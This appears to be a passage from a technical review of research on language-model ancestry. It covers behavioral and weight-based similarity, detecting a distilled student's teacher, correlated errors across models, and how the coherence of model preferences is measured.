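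$$D(m,m') = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert E_m[i] - E_{m'}[i] \rVert$$

where $E_m[i]$ is the embedding of model $m$'s response to question $i$, and $N$ is 10,000.

The researchers checked the map with two other distances. The first combines the 10,000 disagreements between two models into a single score, giving most weight to the questions that best distinguish some pairs of models from others. The second, the Gromov–Wasserstein discrepancy, compares the overall shape of each model's collection of responses, such as whether they form a few tight clusters or spread out evenly. It doesn't take into account which response belongs to which question.

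With the main distance, 21 of the 32 models had a nearest neighbor from their own family, compared with about five expected by chance given the family sizes. This fell to 17 with the condensed score and to 14 with the Gromov–Wasserstein discrepancy, which paired Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview with Qwen3.7-Max. Family likeness is therefore real, but its strength depends on the distance used.

Later models also tended to be closer to models from other families. When the researchers repeated the analysis with three other embedding models, the correlation between release date and distance to other families was between −0.52 and −0.55. Qiao and colleagues call this trend descriptive because the analysis doesn't identify its cause. GPT-2, released in 2019, is by far the most distant model on the map and may account for some of the slope. The benchmark probably contributes too, because many of its questions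 have one right answer. As models improve, more of them give that answer and their responses become more alike, though they might still differ as much as ever on questions of taste.

Qiao and colleagues also prove that models can converge without common descent. Two models will behave alike, whatever their designs, if each closely fits its training target, the two targets are similar, and the training covers the kinds of questions that the researchers ask. These conditions are sufficient for convergence, but the proof doesn't establish what made actual models converge.

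Convergence makes similarity weaker evidence of descent because unrelated models also become more alike. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 10% chance that model B descends from model A, then finds that the two are very similar. If 90% of parent-child pairs are that similar but only 5% of unrelated pairs are, the probability of descent rises to 67%. If convergence raises the share of unrelated pairs that are that similar to 45%, the same finding raises the probability to only 18%. A similarity threshold that worked for 2023 models could therefore produce many false accusations among 2026 models.

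None of these distances measures coherence.

### Checking behavior against weights

When the weights are public, researchers can test a suspected relationship without relying on behavior. Chen, Shang and Liu (2026), in *Who Built This Model?*, measured the overall size of each weight matrix $W$ in a model by taking the square root of the sum of its squared entries:

$$t(W) = \sqrt{\sum_{i,j} W_{ij}^2}$$

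The researchers record this number for every layer, which gives a profile that rises and falls through the model. Their main score is the average correlation between two models' profiles. It can be close to 1 even if the models have different numbers of layers, because the researchers stretch the shorter profile to match the longer one.

Pairs of models that share a base all scored at least 0.997, while pairs that share only a series, such as the 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, scored at most 0.930. It was harder to distinguish a shared series from no relationship. A randomly chosen pair from the same series scored higher than a randomly chosen independent pair only 85% of the time. For example, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, which come from different companies, scored 0.622, while two sizes of Llama 2 scored 0.451. Scores within a series can also be fragile. Adding a small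 amount of random noise to the weights reduced the score for two Gemma models from 0.617 to 0.029, although pairs with a shared base stayed above 0.99.

This gives some direct evidence about successive generations. Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen3-14B, which have the same nominal size, scored 0.588, far below every pair with a shared base. Four such comparisons between the two generations averaged 0.479. Qwen3 therefore probably didn't start from Qwen2.5's weights, despite the shared name. If so, anything it shares with Qwen2.5 must have come through text, the developer's methods or convergence.

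Ancestry can also remain detectable in a model's weights when it is no longer clear from the model's behavior. Post-training can move a model's answers closer to those of another family, as it did for Nvidia's derivative of Llama 3.3. In Chen and colleagues' tests, every post-trained model still had a weight similarity of almost 1 to its base. A second measure, which compares the main directions in the weight matrices, varied with the amount of training. For Llama 3.1 8B, it fell from 0.976 after fine-tuning on a tenth of a dataset to 0.889 after fine-tuning on all of it.

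The opposite case is a student that behaves like its teacher but has none of its weights. Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, trained such students from fresh weights, along with independent models and true descendants. They removed from each layer a pattern that training produces in almost any network of this type, then compared what remained. On two small benchmarks, every true descendant scored higher than every independent model and every student. The score also stayed the same when they rearranged a model's internal units in ways that change its weights but not its behavior, as someone might do to disguise a copy. However, the language-model benchmark contained only three distilled students, and the method works only for models with the same number and width of layers.

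A check of this kind might settle where Palmyra X5 came from if Writer gave an auditor access to its weights. It also helps researchers avoid circular reasoning. If they classify models as relatives because they behave alike, they can't then use that similarity as evidence that relatives behave alike. A study of whether coherence is inherited therefore needs a family tree based on weights or records.

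### Why a tree is the wrong shape

Even a perfect record of descent may not form a tree, because a model can have more than one parent. The DeepSeek-R1 students got their weights from Qwen or Llama and much of their later behavior from DeepSeek-R1. A merged model combines two or more sets of weights, and a developer may train a model on text from several teachers at once.

A small example shows what goes wrong. Suppose there are four students, one for each combination of two bases and two teachers:

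| | Teacher 1 | Teacher 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Base A | W | X |
| Base B | Y | Z |

Suppose also that students with the same base or the same teacher are 4 apart, while students that share neither are 8 apart. The students can be split into two pairs in three ways. The distances within the pairs add up to 8 for WX and YZ, 8 for WY and XZ, and 16 for WZ and XY. In any tree, the two largest of these sums must be equal. Here they are 16 and 8, so no tree can reproduce the distances.

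A tree-building program will still produce a tree. It may group the students only by base or only by teacher, and a small random difference in the distances could decide which. If the teachers had no effect, any two students with different bases would be 8 apart. The sums would then be 8, 16 and 16, and a tree with one branch for each of the two bases would fit perfectly.

A network would be more accurate, with several lines allowed into each model and different kinds of line for weights and text. Biologists use similar networks for hybrid species. Qiu and colleagues' sets also allow several ancestors, but the ancestors in their benchmark form chains of parent and grandparent rather than two sources combined in one model.

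### Finding a student's teacher

To reconstruct ancestry from text, researchers have to identify the teacher, the model whose outputs a student model was trained on. In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) trained copies of GPT-2 on the outputs of five larger models and tried to identify each student's teacher. Measuring how closely the students' texts resembled the teachers' worked hardly better than guessing. Choosing the teacher that assigned a student's text the highest probability didn't help either, because some models assign higher probabilities than others to almost any text.

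The researchers got better results from grammar. They reduced each text to parts of speech, so that "a gripping crime drama" became article, adjective, noun, noun. They trained a simple classifier on the teachers' most common sequences of four parts of speech, then applied it to the students' texts. It identified the right teacher 51% to 71% of the time, depending on the task, compared with 20% by chance. A classifier that used words and short phrases reached 44% to 68%, so grammar has only a modest advantage. The students evidently copied some of their teachers' sentence structure, but not distinctively enough to prove which model taught them.

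Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, got much better results by adding an earlier version of the student. They ask how much better the student has become at predicting each teacher's text:

$$\text{score}(T) = \ell_R(T) - \ell_S(T)$$

Here $\ell_S(T)$ is the student's average error in predicting text by teacher $T$, and $\ell_R(T)$ is the error of the earlier version, called the reference. Suppose the student's errors are 0.9 on teacher A's text and 0.7 on teacher B's, and the reference's were 1.4 and 0.8. The student has improved by 0.5 on A's text and by only 0.1 on B's, so A is the likelier teacher. The student's error is lower on B's text because that text was already easy to predict.

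Rawat and colleagues tested this on 19 students they had trained themselves, with four candidate teachers for each. The method identified the teacher every time. Using only the student's error, they identified Llama 3.3 70B in 29% of cases and the other two teachers, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-120B, in none. Comparing the student with an earlier version of itself also shows which model learned from the other, because it measures how the student changed over time. Symmetrical distances cannot show this.

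For QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from the Qwen developers, the best match among the candidates was DeepSeek-R1. This is weaker evidence than the controlled tests provide, because the candidate teachers may have learned from one another and QwQ's developers may have used text from a model that was not on the list. Rawat and colleagues also found that OpenAI's o1 and o3 models use unusual characters exceptionally often, and that students trained on their text pick up the habit. Such a specific habit is harder to explain by convergence than a general similarity in style.

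To use the method, an auditor needs the probabilities that both the student and its earlier version assign to a given text, but many commercial services return only text. The auditor also needs samples of the teacher's writing. If the teacher's developer shows users the final answers but hides the reasoning, the auditor cannot score the reasoning, which might be the text from which the student learned most. The earlier version must also have had little contact with the teacher, or there will be little change left to detect. Rawat and colleagues assume that a student had at most one of the candidates as its teacher, in the last stage of its training. They did not test models that learned from several teachers over several stages, though many models may now be trained this way.

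## Do related models make the same mistakes?

A shared mistake can be better evidence that two models are related than a shared correct answer. If two students both write that Lyon is the capital of France, a teacher may suspect that one copied from the other or that both used the same faulty book. If they both write Paris, they probably just learned the right answer. Models that share weights, training text or a teacher model might share mistakes for similar reasons. Two models have correlated errors when they share more mistakes than would be expected from their accuracies alone, and most of the difficulty is in working out that expected number.

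### Correcting for accuracy

Counting how often two models agree is a misleading way to compare their mistakes, because accurate models agree whenever both are right. Two unrelated models that each answer 90% of questions correctly will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of them. If each answers 50% correctly, the figure is 50%.

Error consistency, a score that Geirhos and colleagues introduced in 2020 to compare image classifiers with people, corrects for this. Let $a_1$ and $a_2$ be the two accuracies, and let $c_{\text{obs}}$ be the share of questions on which both models are right or both are wrong. Then

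$$c_{\text{exp}} = a_1 a_2 + (1-a_1)(1-a_2), \qquad k = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

The score $k$ is 0 if the models agree exactly as often as independent models would, and 1 if they agree on every question. Suppose that two models with accuracies of 0.8 and 0.7 answer 100 questions:

| | Expected if independent | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 56 | 65 |
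| Both wrong | 6 | 15 |
| Only one right | 38 | 20 |

The expected agreement is 0.62 and the observed agreement is 0.80, so $k$ is 0.18/0.38, or 0.47. These two models could not have scored 1 because their accuracies differ. They could agree on at most 90 questions, which would give a score of 0.74.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) identifies two weaknesses in error consistency. The metric treats any two wrong answers as agreement, even if one model chose B and the other chose D. It also ignores confidence, so it treats a model that gives two options probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 the same as one that gives them 0.99 and 0.01.

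Their alternative is CAPA, short for chance adjusted probabilistic agreement. For a set $D$ of multiple-choice questions, where question $x$ has the options $O(x)$, it is

$$c^p_{\text{obs}} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\sum_{o \in O(x)} p_1(o)\,p_2(o)$$

$$c^p_{\text{exp}} = \bar p_1 \bar p_2 + (1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)\,\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\frac{1}{|O(x)|-1}, \qquad \kappa_p = \frac{c^p_{\text{obs}} - c^p_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c^p_{\text{exp}}}$$

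Here $p_1(o)$ is the probability that model 1 gives to option $o$, and $\bar p_1$ is the average probability it gives to the correct option. The observed term is the chance that the models would pick the same option if each sampled its answer from its own probabilities. The expected term treats all wrong options as equally likely, so two models that both miss a four-option question are expected to pick the same wrong option a third of the time.

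In the example above, suppose every question has four options and each model puts all its probability on one of them. The expected agreement is then 0.56 + 0.06/3, or 0.58. CAPA is 0.52 if the models chose the same wrong option on all 15 questions that both missed, and 0.29 if they did so on only five. Error consistency is 0.47 in both cases.

Because CAPA uses probabilities, a low score doesn't rule out descent. Suppose a model answers only two-option questions and always gives 0.7 to the right option and 0.3 to the wrong one. If we compare it with an exact copy of itself, the observed and expected agreement are both 0.58, so CAPA is zero.

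### How often two models share a wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models that both missed a question had chosen the same wrong option. Most of the data came from two public leaderboards. Stanford's HELM had answers from 71 models to 14,042 questions with four options each. The other, from the model-hosting company Hugging Face, had answers from 349 models to 12,032 questions, most of them with ten options.

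If models picked among the wrong options at random, they would match 33% of the time on HELM and 12.7% of the time on the Hugging Face leaderboard. The actual averages were 60% and 42.3%. Every pair of models on the Hugging Face leaderboard beat the random rate, as did 97.5% of the pairs on HELM.

A few pairs agreed much more often. When Llama 3.2 90B Vision and Llama 3.1 70B were both wrong, they gave the same answer 97% of the time, which makes sense if Meta built the vision model from the text model. For Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3, which predates Palmyra X5, the figure was 99.87%. They both missed about 22% of the questions, and their answers differed on only about four of some 3,000 shared errors. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated relationship between the two. Convergence is a poor explanation for a match this close. Both names may refer to one underlying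 model, or the leaderboard's records may contain an error.

In a third dataset, 20 models rated how well resumes fitted job descriptions. These ratings have no answer key, so the researchers rated some of the resume-job pairs themselves and tested whether the models differed from the human ratings in the same direction.

They then used a regression to estimate how much each characteristic of a pair adds to its error agreement, with the others held fixed. The last row of the table sums the separate effects of each model's accuracy and the extra effect of both being accurate.

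| Characteristic of the pair | Hugging Face | HELM | Resumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same company | +0.066 | +0.022 | +0.021 |
| Same architecture | +0.076 | not available | not available |
| Both one standard deviation above average accuracy | +0.050 | +0.135 | +0.086 |

On the Hugging Face leaderboard, coming from the same company and having the same architecture together add about 14 percentage points to the rate at which two models share errors. Models of similar size also share more errors. On HELM, however, high accuracy adds about six times as much as coming from the same company. For the resume ratings, the effect of a shared company is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The regressions explain 34% of the variation in shared errors between pairs of models on the Hugging Face leaderboard, 61% on HELM and 42% for resumes.

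None of these characteristics directly measures descent. Two models can share an architecture but have unrelated weights, and the regression doesn't include data on which models were trained on text generated by which others.

### Accurate models from different developers

Goel and colleagues also found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. They sorted 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard into five groups by accuracy and calculated each model's average CAPA with the other models in its group, leaving out those from the same developer. Similarity rose with accuracy on both MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

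The study left out models from the same developer so that distillation and continued training wouldn't produce the trend. This helps, but models from different developers can also be related. For example, DeepSeek built its distilled R1 models on Qwen and Llama.

Part of the trend could come from mistakes in the answer key. Suppose a test of four-option questions has the wrong key for 40 of them, and two models answer all 40 correctly. Scoring against the key counts these as 40 matching errors. If the models are weak, they might also both get 300 other questions wrong. With random choices among the three wrong options, they would match on about 100 of these, so their error agreement would be 140/340, or 41%. If the models are strong and both get only 30 other questions wrong, they would match on about 10, and their error agreement would be 50/70, or 71%. The stronger pair's agreement is higher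 only because the questions with wrong keys make up a larger share of its shared errors.

A sound question can have much the same effect, for instance if one wrong option is especially tempting to anyone who knows a little about the subject. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure doesn't account for this or for how hard each question is.

### When hard questions look like kinship

Differences in question difficulty alone can produce a high score. Suppose that the two models in the first example, with accuracies of 0.8 and 0.7, both answer the easiest 60 questions correctly. On each of the 40 hard ones, the first model has a 50% chance of being right and the second, independently, has a 25% chance. On average, they will both be right on 65 questions and both be wrong on 15, as in the table. Error consistency is again 0.47, although the models are similar only in which questions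 they find hard.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalyzed both leaderboards with a baseline that includes difficulty. (Nikhil Garg is also an author of the paper on correlated errors.) They used item response theory, a method from educational testing, which in its simplest form gives the probability that model $j$ is right on item $i$ as

$$\Pr(Y_{ij}=1) = \Phi(a_i\theta_j + d_i)$$

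where $\theta_j$ is the model's ability, $d_i$ is how easy the item is, $a_i$ is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones, and $\Phi$ turns the result into a probability. They treated every answer option as a separate item, so the baseline can also allow for a tempting wrong option. They then subtracted these predictions from the actual results and measured how far the remainders still rose and fell together.

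When the baseline accounted for question difficulty, the excess correlation shrank substantially on both leaderboards, and for some pairs of models it went from strongly positive to slightly negative. This doesn't contradict the preliminary check by Goel and colleagues, who found that similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions. They were testing whether difficulty explains why similarity rises with accuracy, whereas Jo and colleagues were measuring how much excess similarity there is.

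Researchers may interpret the same kind of figure differently. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) compared which questions four models answered correctly and reports correlations of 0.40 to 0.52 between the models. The paper uses this result to support treating the other models' accuracy as a rough measure of a question's difficulty, but another researcher could take it as evidence of correlated errors.

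Researchers usually have to estimate difficulty from the models themselves, which can hide similarities between them. When Jo and colleagues fitted their baseline to OpenAI's models alone, almost no excess correlation remained, although these models probably have a good deal in common. A question that every OpenAI model misses looks hard if there are no other models to get it right. As the researchers added models from other companies, the excess correlation among the OpenAI models grew. They also prove that a flexible enough baseline can account for any pattern of agreement.

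When the analysis allowed for two kinds of ability instead of one, the Hugging Face models formed two clusters. These seemed to reflect the models' contributors, families and development methods, and had little to do with overall accuracy or strength in particular subjects. Jo and colleagues conclude that these models share some errors for reasons other than the difficulty of the questions. They could not tell whether this was also true of the HELM models, which were less varied.

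In lineage research, the baseline should therefore account for question difficulty but not for family resemblance. One way to do this is to estimate difficulty from models outside the families being compared.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, took a step in this direction with 38 models, including GPT-5.6, and ten benchmarks. For each pair, they used the other 36 models to estimate how often two wrong answers to a question match. If $p_i$ and $p_j$ are the two models' error rates and $\bar h$ is this average matching rate, the expected share of identical errors among the questions that at least one of them misses is

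$$\frac{p_i\,p_j}{p_i+p_j-p_i\,p_j}\;\bar h$$

The average excess was about 0.14, on a scale where 0 is this expected level and 1 is the maximum, so tempting wrong options don't explain all of the agreement. But the formula uses each model's overall error rate, which ignores that some questions are harder than others. In the example with 60 easy and 40 hard questions, if any two models that miss the same question choose the same wrong option 60% of the time, the excess is 0.19 even though the models are independent. Differences in difficulty could account for much of the 0.14.

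Tieman and Markou also found a link between shared errors and the way models write. They collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended prompts, then measured how much space a file-compression program saved by compressing two models' texts together instead of separately. The program saves more space when the texts have more patterns in common. They subtracted the part of the saving that came from using the same characters equally often. Pairs whose texts had less in common shared fewer errors on all ten benchmarks, after controlling for accuracy and similarity of meaning. The average correlation was −0.22, which is weak but suggests that some of what makes a model's prose recognizable has the same origin as its mistakes. Similarity of meaning had no clear relation to shared errors after controlling for accuracy.

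### Separating the causes

Difficulty and faulty answer keys are the easiest causes of shared errors to check. Researchers can have experts correct the key and see whether the errors remain. They can also give the questions to people. If those who answer wrong favor the same wrong option as the models, the question itself is probably enough to explain the agreement.

The effect of shared training data is harder to isolate, because most developers collect text from the same public web. Results from the Pythia and RWKV models show that shared text can make models with unrelated weights predict similar words, so it could plausibly also make them repeat the same falsehoods. A direct test would be to train two small models from scratch with a set of false statements in only one model's training text, then repeat the experiment with the statements in both. If shared data causes shared errors, the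 two models should repeat the same falsehoods only in the second case.

After distillation, a student model should give some of its teacher's wrong answers that it did not give before. Students of the same teacher should also come to share these errors, even if they started from different base models. Comparing the student with its earlier version makes the test informative, as in Rawat and colleagues' method for finding a student's teacher, because the student and teacher may have shared many errors before distillation.

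Researchers could test the effect of common methods by starting from one base model and varying only the post-training. Goel and colleagues found that similarity rose more steeply with accuracy among models trained to follow instructions, which might mean that post-training pushes models toward the same errors. But models also learn from one another's text during post-training, so distillation could also explain the finding. The pattern seemed to hold even for models with Mamba, a different kind of architecture, which makes architecture a less likely cause.

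These explanations can all be partly true, and the commercial models of greatest interest are the hardest to test because outsiders can't retrain them. Related models share more errors than unrelated ones, but unrelated models share so many that shared mistakes are weak evidence of descent unless they are nearly identical over thousands of questions.

### The Artificial Hivemind dispute

The choice of baseline matters just as much for questions with no right answer. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues asked 25 models 100 open-ended questions, 50 times each, and measured how similar the answers were in meaning. The average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, where 1 means identical in meaning. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, from different companies, reached 0.81 and used some of the same phrases to advertise an iPhone case. The 50 most similar answers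 to a question came from about eight models on average. The researchers suggest shared data and contamination with synthetic text as possible causes but leave the question open.

For comparison, randomly paired answers to different questions had similarities of only 0.1 to 0.2. The current version of the paper describes this range as a reference for the scale, not a matched baseline. It is certainly a very low bar, because an advertisement for a phone case and an answer about oxygen in the atmosphere would differ no matter which model wrote them.

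*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, September 2026) proposed a stricter comparison. It used answers shared by the original researchers and compared pairs that responded to the same prompt with different ideas, such as a metaphor comparing time to a river and one comparing it to a thief. The typical similarity of these pairs was 0.72 when an algorithm grouped the answers by idea and 0.70 when a language model did. Between 20% and 32% of the pairs exceeded 0.8, the threshold for strong similarity. Much of the apparent homogeneity therefore comes from answering the same prompt.

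Some of the effect remains. In the original study, 61.2% of same-prompt pairs had a similarity above 0.8, about two to three times the share among pairs with different ideas. However, that figure measures how often a single model repeats itself under settings meant to increase variety, not how much different models resemble one another. Average similarity between models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, and the low end is about what Schaeffer and colleagues found for different ideas, so the evidence of excess similarity between models is weaker than the ratio suggests.

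Their own baseline may also be too strict. It comes entirely from language models' answers, so any style common to all models is already part of it and drops out of the comparison. Similarly, the errors shared by OpenAI's models disappeared when only those models were available to define difficulty.

Counting ideas avoids some of these problems. Jiang and colleagues described two main clusters of metaphors for time, one about a river and one about a weaver. When Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 new metaphors from 15 models, 80.5% mentioned a river and 13.6% a weaver, and many rarer images also appeared. In a set of 2,150 answers in data from Jiang and colleagues, 90.2% mentioned a river and 3.3% a weaver. The models heavily favor the river, but there is no second cluster of comparable size.

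People might also favor comparing time to a river, since the comparison goes back at least to Heraclitus. Neither paper has a set of human answers to the same prompts. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some online but suspected that language models had written most of them. They conclude that the published evidence doesn't establish a hivemind, but they don't rule one out.

### From shared errors to shared coherence

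Scoring against an answer key checks each answer separately, but coherence depends on how several choices fit together. Two models that both name Sydney as the capital of Australia share an error, yet each may still rank Australian cities consistently. A model that gets every factual question right may still make circular choices. Systematic decision biases, such as a tendency to pick the first option, are more relevant to coherence because they can make a model's choices inconsistent, but a test of factual knowledge doesn't isolate them.

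Shared errors are another sign that capable models converge. If two capable models are equally coherent, that alone is no reason to think one inherited its coherence from the other.

Researchers could also adapt error consistency to measure shared incoherence. They would check whether each model's choices among three options are circular, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, rather than whether its answers are right. Suppose that a parent and its offspring each choose circularly on 10 of 100 sets of three options, and that six of those sets are the same for both. They then agree on 92 sets, where independent models with the same rates would be expected to agree on 82, so the score is (0.92 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.56.

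This would suggest that the two models are incoherent in the same places, but difficulty could again explain the overlap. If three options are almost equally good, many models may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, whatever their ancestry. The researchers would need to test unrelated models to find out which sets of options lead models in general to contradict themselves. A score of zero wouldn't show that the two models differ in coherence either, because they could contradict themselves equally often on different sets.

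## How is coherence measured, and is it a stable trait of a model?

Researchers measure coherence by having a model choose between many pairs of options and checking how well a single ranking accounts for its choices. The score could reflect a stable trait of the model, or it could depend mostly on which options the researchers offered and how they asked. If the score changes with the wording of a question, researchers can't use it to tell what a model inherited from its parent.

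### Fitting a utility function to forced choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) assembled 500 short descriptions of possible events, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They showed a model two at a time and asked which state of the world it would prefer. The model could answer only "A" or "B". Because a model's answers can vary between attempts, they usually asked each question ten times. They also asked it with the options swapped.

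Suppose a model chooses a kayak over a horse in all ten answers when the kayak is option A, but in only six of ten when it is option B. The kayak wins 16 of the 20 comparisons, which gives it a 0.8 probability of being chosen. If the model answered "A" every time, each option would win half of the comparisons, and the researchers would record the model as indifferent.

The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, so Mazeika and colleagues asked about only some of them. They began with random pairs, then repeatedly added pairs that seemed closely matched and whose outcomes had appeared in few comparisons.

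They then fitted a random-utility model, in which the value of each option fluctuates around an average. If option $x$ has average utility $\mu_x$ and variance $\sigma_x^2$, the probability of choosing it over $y$ is

$$p_{xy} = \Phi(z), \qquad z = \frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}$$

Here $z$ is the gap between the two averages relative to how much the values fluctuate. The function $\Phi$ turns a $z$ of 0 into a probability of 0.5, a $z$ of 1 into 0.84, and larger values into probabilities closer to 1. If the kayak has an average utility of 1 and the horse 0, and both have a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the kayak 84% of the time. If both variances are 2, the figure falls to 69%.

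Mazeika and colleagues measured coherence mainly by how well these utilities predicted comparisons they had left out of the fitting. For each such pair, they checked whether the model usually chose the option with the higher fitted utility. Utilities fitted to haphazard choices would not predict other choices well. The accuracy of these predictions rose steadily with scale, which they approximated by a model's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test.

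They also drew random sets of three options and calculated how often the model's choices among them would form a cycle. In the largest models this happened less than 1% of the time, compared with 25% for a model that chose by coin flip. Larger models also came closer to expected utility, meaning that they valued a gamble closer to the average value of its possible results.

The trend with scale could partly reflect what two developers changed as they made larger models. The main text counts 18 open models and five commercial ones, but the appendix lists 28 open models. Of those 28, 23 belong to the Llama or Qwen families, and members of one family are not independent observations. All of the models on the list are chat models, so the study can't show whether coherence was already present before post-training.

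### Close calls and the order of the options

The cycle rate depends on the options as well as the model. Suppose a model has one stable ordering but some randomness in its answers. If it chooses A over B and B over C with probability 0.95, and A over C with probability 0.99, its three answers form a cycle about 1% of the time. If the ordering is the same but the options are closer, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.7, the answers form a cycle about 22% of the time, almost as often as with coin flips.

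Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models have more decisive preferences, which would reduce their cycle rate even if the underlying orderings were no more consistent. Their method of selecting pairs also makes models harder to compare. Two options that are closely matched for one model may be far apart for another, so different models answered different sets of questions.

Another problem is that the order of the options can affect the choice. Even advanced models sometimes picked the same letter whichever option it stood for. In a sample of close comparisons, GPT-4o tended to favor "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favored "B". Mazeika and colleagues argue that this is how a model expresses indifference when it has to pick one option. They show that fitted utilities predict choices much better after the two orders are averaged. But averaging would also help if the preference for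 a letter were a bias, because it cancels out that preference in either case. If a model changes its choice when the options are swapped, averaging also records a tie, so this inconsistency doesn't lower the model's measured coherence.

In *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026), Wasson, Song and colleagues kept the two orders separate. They gave five models pairs of short scenarios, each violating one of seven moral principles, such as loyalty, fairness or physical care, and asked which violation was worse. Seven principles form 21 pairs. They used six sets of scenarios of decreasing severity, each in both orders, for 12 tests per model and 60 in all. With reasoning switched off, they read the probabilities that the model assigned to "1" and "2" as its first token instead of sampling answers.

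In 36 of the 60 tests (60%), a single ranking of the seven principles matched the model's preference in every pair. Coin flips would produce a consistent ranking of seven items only about 0.24% of the time. Only eight tests (13%) met a stricter standard that required the model to favor the higher-ranked principle with a probability of at least 0.9 in every pair. GPT-5.2 accounted for six of those eight.

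Reversing the order of the scenarios changed the ranking, or where it broke down, in 26 of 30 cases. In one set, Grok ranked violations of physical care as the worst of the seven in one order and the second least bad in the other.

When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's probabilities over all 12 tests, four of the five models had a consistent ranking. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, this average ranking differed from the model's ranking in every single test. Some variation between sets of scenarios is reasonable, because the scenarios differ. But averaging can evidently create a ranking that the model never followed, and Mazeika and colleagues' method also relies on averaging, at least over the two orders in which the options are presented.

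### One ordering or several

The random-utility model attributes inconsistent choices to noise around one ordering. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested this assumption on seven open-weight models. The models compared every pair of 50 items in each of four tasks, judging which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people a runaway car should kill, which of two US cities had more inhabitants, and which of two isotopes had the longer half-life. The prompts used four wordings, both item orders and random labels.

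Their test relies on a condition called strong stochastic transitivity. Suppose a model chooses A over B 60% of the time and B over C 84% of the time. A is then at least as good as B, so it should beat C at least as often as B does. In general, if $p_{AB}$ and $p_{BC}$ are both at least one half, then

$$p_{AC} \ge \max(p_{AB},\,p_{BC})$$

A model that chose A over C only 77% of the time would violate the condition even though its usual choices contain no cycle. Chawla and colleagues measured the average size of such violations, then simulated how large they would be if each model had a single ordering and its answers varied only by chance. The actual violations were significantly larger in nearly all cases, and they remained significant with the wording and order fixed. Some of the violations were cycles. For example, GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive,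 and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

This rules out a single ordering with the same amount of independent noise for every option. It doesn't rule out the model that Mazeika and colleagues fitted, which lets each option have its own variance, although Chawla and colleagues count it among the models that must satisfy the condition. Suppose A, B and C have average utilities of 1.5, 1 and 0, and variances of 3.5, 0.5 and 0.5. The formula then gives the probabilities in the example, 60%, 84% and 77%. The violation arises because A's utility varies more, even though the average utilities form a consistent ordering. However, unequal noise can't produce cycles in a model's usual choices, so it doesn't explain what GPT-OSS did.

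Chawla and colleagues propose that a model switches between several orderings, each of them consistent. Switching can produce a cycle in the model's overall choices, just as a majority vote can produce one when every voter has a consistent ranking. If a model follows the rankings A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B a third of the time each, it will choose A over B two thirds of the time, and likewise B over C and C over A.

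They fitted a statistical model with up to five orderings and some purely random answers. In most cases, it predicted held-out comparisons at least as well as a single ordering did. The number of orderings varied greatly between tasks, even for the same language model. Gemma 4 31B had effectively one ordering for moral dilemmas, populations and half-lives, but about three for jokes. OLMo 3 7B had one for half-lives and almost five for populations. Several orderings on a factual task may simply reflect confusion about a few items. For example, DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked Denver third among the 50 cities in two of its orderings, but 41st in its main one.

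Wasson and colleagues tested the same idea directly and found less support for it. They checked whether any mixture of consistent orderings could produce each language model's choice probabilities. For instance, if a model always chooses A over B and B over C, every ordering in the mixture must put A above C, so the model must always choose A over C. Only 13 of the 60 tests (22%) met all such requirements. Every pattern that Chawla and colleagues' model can generate would pass this test, so the two results conflict somewhat. Differences in the language models and tasks may explain this. The standards also differ, since a mixture can be the better predictor without fitting the probabilities exactly, but Wasson and colleagues counted any deviation as a failure.

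The difference between noise and several orderings matters for inheritance. If a parent switches between three consistent orderings, an offspring might inherit all three, or only one and look far more coherent than its parent.

### Adding an option that should not matter

Economists have a longer list of requirements for a rational chooser. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, tested twelve models on six of them. The models chose between investment portfolios, each described only by its expected return and its risk. Four of the requirements concern how a model ranks the portfolios or responds to identical and additional ones:

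| Requirement | What the researchers tested | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | Choosing a portfolio with a better combination of return and risk | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Transitivity | No cycles among three portfolios | 0.857 | 1.000 |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Same odds between two portfolios after adding a clearly worse third | 0.122 | 0.920 |
| Reflexivity | No preference between two identical portfolios | 0.000 | 0.836 |

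The models almost never contradicted themselves about which portfolio was better, but the strength of their preferences changed when a useless third option appeared. Buchanan and Foster call this requirement, independence of irrelevant alternatives, the weakest, although eleven of the twelve models scored lower on reflexivity. They consider the reflexivity failures harmless because a model that favors one answer letter when the two portfolios are identical gets the same investment either way.

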